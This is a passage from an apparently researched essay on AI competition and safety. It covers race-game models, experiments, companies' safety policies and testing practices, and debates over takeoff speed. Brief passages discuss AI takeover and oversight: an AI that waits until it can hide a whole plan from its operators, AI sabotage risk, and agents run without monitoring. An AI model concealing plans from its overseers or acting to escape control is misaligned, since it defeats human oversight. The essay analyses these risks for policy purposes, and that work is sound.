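The finance scholar David Tan is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). He argues that a larger shared catastrophe would not deter anyone from deploying AGI, because it would hurt those who waited just as much.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth V, it costs I to deploy, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each of the two competitors loses D. The follower gets a share S of a safe AGI's value. The payoffs are

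leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever V is more than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A competitor there deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

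The cancellation holds only if the rival's AGI is exactly as dangerous as one's own. In Tan's model, π rises with time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. Suppose instead that waiting gives the rival time to make its AGI safer. In the table below, V is 100, I is 10, the follower gets no share, and AGI deployed today has a 50 percent chance of being safe.

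| Choice | Catastrophe costs each 200 | Catastrophe costs each 400 | Catastrophe costs each 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy today | −60 | −160 | −260 |
| Wait, and the rival deploys today | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Wait, and the rival deploys later at 60% safety | −80 | −160 | −240 |

If the rival is about to deploy anyway, going first is better by 40 in every column, as Tan says. If waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the advantage of going first is 20 in the first column, zero in the second and −20 in the third. The size of the catastrophe then matters, and if it is large enough, waiting is better even for a competitor certain to lose the prize. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if delay would not make the rival's system any safer, either because the rival won't wait or because it wouldn't use the time for safety work.

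Both competitors would also do better if neither deployed, because each would get 0 instead of −60 or −100. Tan leaves out that possibility because he assumes the race is already under way. Grace's payoffs gave a similar result for a player whose rival was certain to build. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, states can pause. If the harm from losing control is above one threshold, a state pauses if its rival does, and above another, it pauses even if the rival keeps racing.

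Tan shows that the harm from a catastrophe, D, also affects the decision to race if a competitor thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, but in this case greater harm favours haste. If the competitor thinks its AGI is ten percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe, every extra 100 units of harm add 10 to the value of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have justified competing in this way. It could lead the developers who most fear catastrophe to deploy soonest.

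Tan proposes two remedies. In the first, a developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to make the developer as careful as someone who counted both competitors' losses. He concedes that nobody could deposit that much, but thinks smaller sums would help. The second remedy is for the winner to share the prize. With D at 200 in the example, the follower would need about 48 percent of the prize. A promise that large would be hard to believe from a winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

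He also argues that a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them, would change little because it would mainly raise people's estimate of D. But it might also lower their estimate of π, which does not cancel out. In the example, going first is better only while π is above 10 percent, so a failure that convinced developers their systems would almost certainly go wrong would stop them even under Tan's assumptions.

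### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game based on the 2019 model with 338 people recruited online. Each player ran a company racing one other company. A safe choice moved the company one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The company in front won 100 points, while each round earned a company only 0.6 to 2.4 points. But a winner that had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and the chance was proportionally smaller for a winner that had chosen it less often.

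If the 2019 thresholds carried over to this game, players should have cut corners at 60 percent risk and taken care at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make players act more safely, but they found no significant difference between the two groups. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. When players were level and a player's own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. This is consistent with a race to the bottom.

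The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After both players had chosen safely, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. This pattern did not appear among players whose last choice had been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the patterns do not establish cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

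### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act out the arrival of very advanced AI. Players have more freedom than they would in a choice between two options. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early account of the work, suggested that such games could reveal plausible futures and critical decisions as well as teach. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

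Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team devises and takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree". It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The last stage of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

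Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Company teams almost always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it until the end. Several teams often reached the last stage in the same turn, and each then rolled dice to see whether its AI was safe. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader, which was a more violent form of the gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model. The few agreements to slow down or build the AI jointly usually had at least one defector.

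Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the arguments about AI risk well. Restraint was possible at earlier stages, and games tended to go better when players cooperated early or paused development before AGI.

The game's designers built much of what they observed into the game. They gave teams conditions for victory, and made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first. Players who deploy a dangerous AI risk only a bad roll of the dice, and they gain little by waiting because the game is about to end. Real company directors, by contrast, would have their own lives at stake and could postpone a decision for another month. Most players were Europeans and Americans, so the observation that China's government usually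 acted responsibly shows how Westerners imagine that government.

The reporting adds further uncertainty because the three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also ran no comparison, such as one in which half the groups had no rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. Planners can use it to find moves they have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, but how often a move occurs in the game is not an estimate of how likely it is in reality.

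### Where the models conflict

| Model | What raises the risk | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Naudé and Dimitri (chance that anyone builds AGI) | A second prize for lesser AI | A tax on the prize, or more difficult research |
| Han and colleagues | A near finish, more developers, or a large gain in speed from cutting corners | Safety rules when the chance of a setback is in the middle range |
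| Stafford and colleagues | Enmity, a capable state slightly behind, or safety gains that bring a dangerous technology into use | Less enmity, and a hostile, capable follower catching up or falling hopelessly behind |
| Tan | A prize that goes only to the winner, or a belief that one's own AGI is safer | Liability for unsafe deployment, or a shared prize |

The models give different results for close races. In the 2013 model, a small lead was more dangerous than a large one when teams knew one another's strength. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that catches up has also learned to use the technology more safely. So it matters whether the follower caught up by understanding its systems better or just by copying the leader's.

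Safety research has mixed effects too. In the 2013 model, where every competitor is going to finish, faster ways to test AI reduce the danger. When competitors can wait, better safety also gives them a reason to deploy sooner. In Tan's model, raising π from 50 to 80 percent lowers the value at which a competitor deploys AGI from 20 to 12.5, but also makes that AGI less likely to fail.

A reward for coming second can either discourage or encourage racing. Tan would give it to the loser after someone has built a safe AGI, which reduces the incentive to deploy first. Naudé and Dimitri's second prize goes to teams that build advanced AI on the way to AGI, which gives them a reason to keep racing. AI companies today already earn a great deal of this intermediate reward through sales, but no binding agreement provides the reward Tan proposes.

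## Whether competition has made developers less careful

The models show when a competitor would gain by cutting precautions, but not whether any real company has done so. Evidence about real companies comes from release dates, staff leaks, and the safety policies that companies publish and later rewrite. It is patchy because companies control most of what outsiders see.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any opening sentence for several plausible paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size, but withheld the larger versions and the training data because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as spam and fake news. It released intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model on 5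 November.

OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2 and hoped that withholding the full model would give researchers time to prepare. Some people cooperated, including Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who thought he had reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI's staff. But in August, about six months after OpenAI withheld the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a full-sized copy. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

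Some critics had called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model a publicity stunt. When OpenAI released it, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated articles, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 of the version released in August. These results don't show that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because precautions against uncertain dangers often turn out to be unnecessary.

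Waiting to release GPT-2 also cost OpenAI little money, because the model had no paying customers. The case therefore tells us little about what a company does when a delay is expensive. In 2020, OpenAI began charging for access to GPT-3, and it never published the model itself. Since then, keeping a model private has protected the company's income as well as the public, so secrecy is weak evidence of caution.

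### Google after ChatGPT

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is a better test, because the competition changed within weeks while Google's technology stayed much the same. Google had held LaMDA back partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and had set up a fast track, called the Green Lane, for reviewing AI products. The next month Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA.

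Competition is the obvious cause. Google may also have learned from ChatGPT's popularity that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. That would be a change of belief about risk, but one prompted by a rival's release. However, these precautions were mostly about fairness and embarrassment, and the report does not show that the faster reviews missed anything dangerous.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

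In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says the new limit was sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

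The timing fits the theory that competition has made developers less careful. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the rivalry among chatbots. By 2025 the company had several close competitors.

OpenAI gave another explanation for testing differently in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised four days after the newspaper's report. The company said new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needed automated tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". Suppose a company that used to release one large model a year now releases ten smaller improvements. If each differs only a little from the last, a week of automated tests may be enough for most of them. But this explanation doesn't answer the complaint that testing had become less thorough, and competition is probably one reason for the faster releases.

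Anthropic's experience shows that the timing of tests can be a misleading measure of a developer's care. Its first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests at least every three months. The company later concluded that testing this often made the tests worse, and extended the interval to six months. In an October 2024 review, it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The looser rule may have led to better tests.

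### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A "High" ability makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" ability creates new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High ability until it has adequate safeguards.

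The framework also covers what happens if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and publishes information to support that.

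The reasoning holds for some dangers. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and an equally capable rival's filters stop 50. Most people whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter filters prevent little harm. The reasoning fails if the danger is a system that nobody can control, because a second such system adds to the danger however careless the first developer was.

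The clause also sets no fixed minimum beyond OpenAI's own judgement of overall risk. If every company adopted it, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. This race to the bottom would be slower and more visible than the one in the hockey game, because each company would have to announce its cut.

Because the clause only permits a cut, it is evidence of what OpenAI expects competition to do, not of what it has already done. In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI had adopted new criteria for the risks it tracks, including that a harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and planned to handle persuasion through its other rules. This change looks more like a changed belief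 about risk than a response to competition, though dropping a category of tests also saves time.

Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI had promised that if a model had a Critical hacking ability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out such an ability in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Disclosing this so quickly was a real precaution, and it showed rivals how far OpenAI had got. Yet people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra by October. OpenAI may have found adequate safeguards by then or decided that the model was below the Critical level. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders make that decision, subject to the board, so a competitor's progress could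 influence it without leaving any trace.

### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic has been more explicit about competition than any other developer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to apply stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

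Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

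These statements are the best documentary evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. They come from Anthropic itself and closely match the reasoning in the formal models. But the company added that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for pressure it expected, and it kept its existing protections against theft and against help with chemical and biological weapons.

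The measures Anthropic gave up were for future models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund give the example of security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. Anthropic used to require this of itself once its models reached higher levels of ability, and now recommends it for the industry.

Anthropic also raised a threshold that its models were approaching. The old policy required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, an AI that could compress two years of progress into one.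 The timing looks bad, but Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the old policy did not require.

The company gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new policy. Anthropic (2026) had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had predicted as an effect of racing.

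Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once the dangers were plain, but American policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for any company to meet. RAND considers its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". A company with no rivals could not have met that standard either, but it could have waited until it was possible. Competition explains why Anthropic was unwilling to stop until it could keep its promise.

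Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that the promise was always conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the second version, in 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. But they worry that other developers will copy the retreat without the new openness that came with it.

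The new policy makes some of Anthropic's caution depend on its position in the race.

| Anthropic's position, once it has or will soon have a model that can greatly speed up AI research | What it undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
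| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific to this case |

In the 2013 model, too, a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the last row the most likely situation and finds "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" in the policy. Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong enough. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* moved slightly toward the critics' position by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well, though it doesn't promise to do so.

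### Models held back and risks disclosed

Companies have also accepted costs that no rival forced on them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a time, by releasing its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June, so that withdrawal is not another example.

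Another model that Anthropic held back is harder to interpret. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a system known only as Model 2, which the company disclosed in August and planned to keep for internal use. On a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that it may be too dangerous to release, too useful to rivals, or too specialised to sell. If Anthropic uses it to build better models, keeping it private could both protect the public and help the company in the race by speeding up its own progress.

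In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Because it planned to let anyone download the model, it could not have added the safeguard later.

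This contradicts the idea that a company under pressure will never sacrifice capability for safety, since Moonshot was under great pressure, with fewer chips than its American rivals. But the skill it sacrificed is one that few ordinary customers pay for. Politics may also have played a part. The month before, American security agencies had accused Moonshot of copying American models, and a model that helped criminals break into American companies would have strengthened the case for sanctions. Moonshot may also have believed that the risk was serious. The test scores are consistent with all three motives.

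Developers have also become more open about risk. Anthropic now publishes an assessment of all its models every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated the danger of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the danger of new biological or chemical weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It separately assessed the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic did. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have little reason to publish the second assessment. However, laws in California and Europe now require some of this information, so competition alone does not determine what developers disclose.

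According to thezvi, Anthropic admitted in the August report that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. These were lapses at a company that takes pride in its care. Haste is a plausible cause, but people make mistakes on large technical projects even without rivals, and thezvi had expected a set of mistakes at least as bad. The disclosures also make Anthropic look worse than a company that had the same accidents and kept quiet.

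### Customers, insurers and copied precautions

Competition can reward care when customers can see the benefit. In February 2023, Google's Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A bank that wants AI to handle its accounts has good reason to pay more for a system that rarely makes mistakes and doesn't leak data. Work on this kind of reliability may also make a model easier to control.

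Customers have much less reason to pay for a filter that stops somebody else from making a weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers, which the market helps to prevent, from catastrophes that hurt other people. A company may go bankrupt before it has paid for a catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

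Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance for $2 billion. Society would save $5 billion a year on average. The company can lose no more than $100 billion, so it would save only $0.5 billion and would do better to skip the precaution, even if it had no competitors. Now suppose the law required it to carry $500 billion of insurance. If the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut the premium by about $2.5 billion, and the company would gain by taking it.

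Insurers could also inspect the company, set safety standards and refuse to cover it. But Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, does not expect this to happen by itself. Ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes, insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, and insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay. For catastrophic risks, where insurers do not yet reward safety, he recommends compulsory cover, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together.

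Imitation has had more effect so far. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these policies. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top" and partly got one, for precautions that a company could take at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost.

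### How far the prediction holds

Every frontier developer is in the race, so researchers can't test the effect of competition by comparing otherwise similar developers that faced different amounts of it. The next best method would be to compare each company's releases that came within a few weeks of a rival's launch with its other releases. For each model, researchers would need to know how many hours testers worked, what problems they found, and how many the company fixed before release. They would also have to account for how much more capable the model was than the last one, since a bigger jump calls for more testing. Companies have most of this information but publish little of it.

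The available evidence suggests that Torres was partly right to warn in 2019 that a race would "almost certainly" compromise safety precautions. Competition led Google to speed up its reviews, and it led Anthropic to withdraw a promise that would have been expensive to keep if no other company did the same. It probably also contributed to OpenAI's shorter tests. However, several protections were stronger in 2026 than in 2023, and companies copied good practices as well as bad ones, so the record does not show rivals steadily removing all their safeguards.

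Stronger safeguards can still leave people in greater danger if the AI itself has become more dangerous. GPT-2 needed few precautions because it could do little harm. If a later model could do ten times as much harm and its safeguards were five times as effective, the risk would double even though no company had weakened its safeguards. Anthropic has set out the precautions it thinks the most capable models will need, but has declined to promise to take all of them unless its competitors do.

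## Whether there is a single dangerous threshold

Someone can accept that competition has weakened some precautions and still expect no catastrophe. In most industries, a company that skips a test may release a faulty product but can fix it afterwards. People who expect AI's capabilities to grow and spread gradually think AI will be similar. They doubt that any system will suddenly become too powerful to correct, or that any company will get far enough ahead to end the race.

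### The case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson defended this position against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate. Hanson thought intelligence consisted of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery would put one project ahead of the rest of the world. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor.

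Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018. "Takeoff" means AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. The first superintelligence would then compete with other very powerful systems, rather than with the world of 2018.

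Christiano made the claim testable by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The economy usually grows about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, which no large economy has ever sustained, so Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. But it would include several years of obvious upheaval, during which rivals could catch up and engineers could learn from the failures of weaker systems.

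Human evolution seems to contradict Christiano's view that AI will improve gradually, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our power. Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. Because AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, he expected them to find most improvements in small steps.

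Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the idea of a single mind that rewrites its own code. He described AI as a collection of services, such as translation or design, each performing a limited task. Services can gradually take over AI research too, because it also consists of tasks. The technology as a whole could then improve itself very quickly without any individual system doing so, and people could still choose the goals and monitor the results. By the time anyone built a dangerous self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services that might help contain it.

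Drexler did not think this would necessarily be slow or safe. He called automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and warned that AI services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged his model still fitted "quite well", although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Today's agents, which can work alone for hours on a loosely described problem, fit his model less well.

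In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming "a separate species". They expect the economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much. They also distinguish capability from power. For example, an AI that can plan a bank transfer cannot make one until somebody gives it access to an account, and the bank can limit the amount, keep records and require a second signature.

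The economy has so far behaved roughly as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But they acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company.

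Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to attackers is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Software that finds flaws in other software has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders adopted it too, and they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, when teenagers could knock large websites offline. They think AI could again favour attackers for a time, especially against schools, hospitals and power grids. Their argument depends on society surviving the first attacks, which is more plausible for stolen data than for an engineered pandemic.

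### Gradual but too fast

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay line by line. He granted that some earlier system always comes close to the one that matters. An hour before Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was close to sustaining one, but it produced much less power than it did afterwards. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95 percent of a plan from its operators would have reason to wait, whereas one that could hide the whole plan might act. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause a very large change in behaviour.

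Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. He expected growth to continue at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulators and slow institutions would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same barriers but find them more reassuring. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore can't settle the dispute, and neither of Christiano's doublings has begun.

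Progress can also be smooth and still be too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within another year. If the share of jobs rose steadily, a law written for AI that could do 20 percent of them, and that took two years to pass, would take effect when AI could do about 73 percent.

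Gradual progress probably lowers the risk, though. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump, but that this was less likely than with one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds a slow takeoff more promising on the whole but not clearly safer in every respect.

The idea that takeoff will be gradual can even be used to argue for building AGI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning its writers think OpenAI's leaders had in mind. On this view, a year during takeoff is worth more to safety researchers than a year before it, so building AI sooner is worthwhile if it makes the takeoff slower. This works only if developers move slowly later, which a race strongly discourages.

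### Whether progress has been smooth

METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that.

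Those figures show steady growth with no sudden leap, but three models are a weak basis for judging whether growth is speeding up. Going from four minutes to 90 takes about four and a half doublings, and going from 90 minutes to 12 hours takes three, so progress across these models slowed in the second year, although the wider trend sped up.

Anthropic looked more formally for a change of pace in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026. It combined results from hundreds of tests of about 300 models into one index, estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together so that models given different tests could be compared. Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

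The answer depended heavily on where the second line began. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break at Opus 4.6, the figures were 15.7 and 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second result depends almost entirely on one jump. Starting a new line just before an unusually high last point will show an acceleration even if that point is a fluke.

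Anthropic tried to guard against this by removing groups of tests and models to see whether the result held. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break at the time. It still warned that few existing tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Mythos Preview was about six points above the old trend, while Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was only about one point above it. Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, so its score does not settle whether the change is lasting.

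A fairly smooth index can also hide a sharp change in what people can do with a model. On a test of finding known flaws in software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 0.67. Yet Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared about fifteen hacking tests and also found a major advance in building attacks. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a modest gain in ability can have large practical consequences, but it does not show that those consequences are irreversible.

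### How much AI speeds up AI research

Faster progress would be more alarming if AI itself had caused it, because each improvement in AI could then speed up the next. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic published several measurements of Claude's contribution, along with their limitations.

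| What Anthropic measured | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level | It measures quantity, not value |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | About 3 times faster in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Much depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| Solving an open problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97 percent of the gap, two researchers 23 percent | People chose the problem and how to score it |
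| Suggesting the next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

In the second row, the goal is fixed and the program can check its own progress. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, so Claude is far better than people at this kind of work. The third row tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, which is a safety problem. The researchers worked on it for about a week, while the agents used a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

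The last row is the best evidence about judgement, which Anthropic considers the main thing its researchers still do better than Claude. When Anthropic repeated the test using moments where the researcher had already chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude can often rescue an investigation that has gone wrong, but would probably do worse than a good researcher if it ran the whole investigation.

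These gains do not speed up progress by the same amount. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people still did the other 10 percent at the old speed, the project would be at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Researchers also need computing power to try out ideas at full scale, and better code supplies only part of that.

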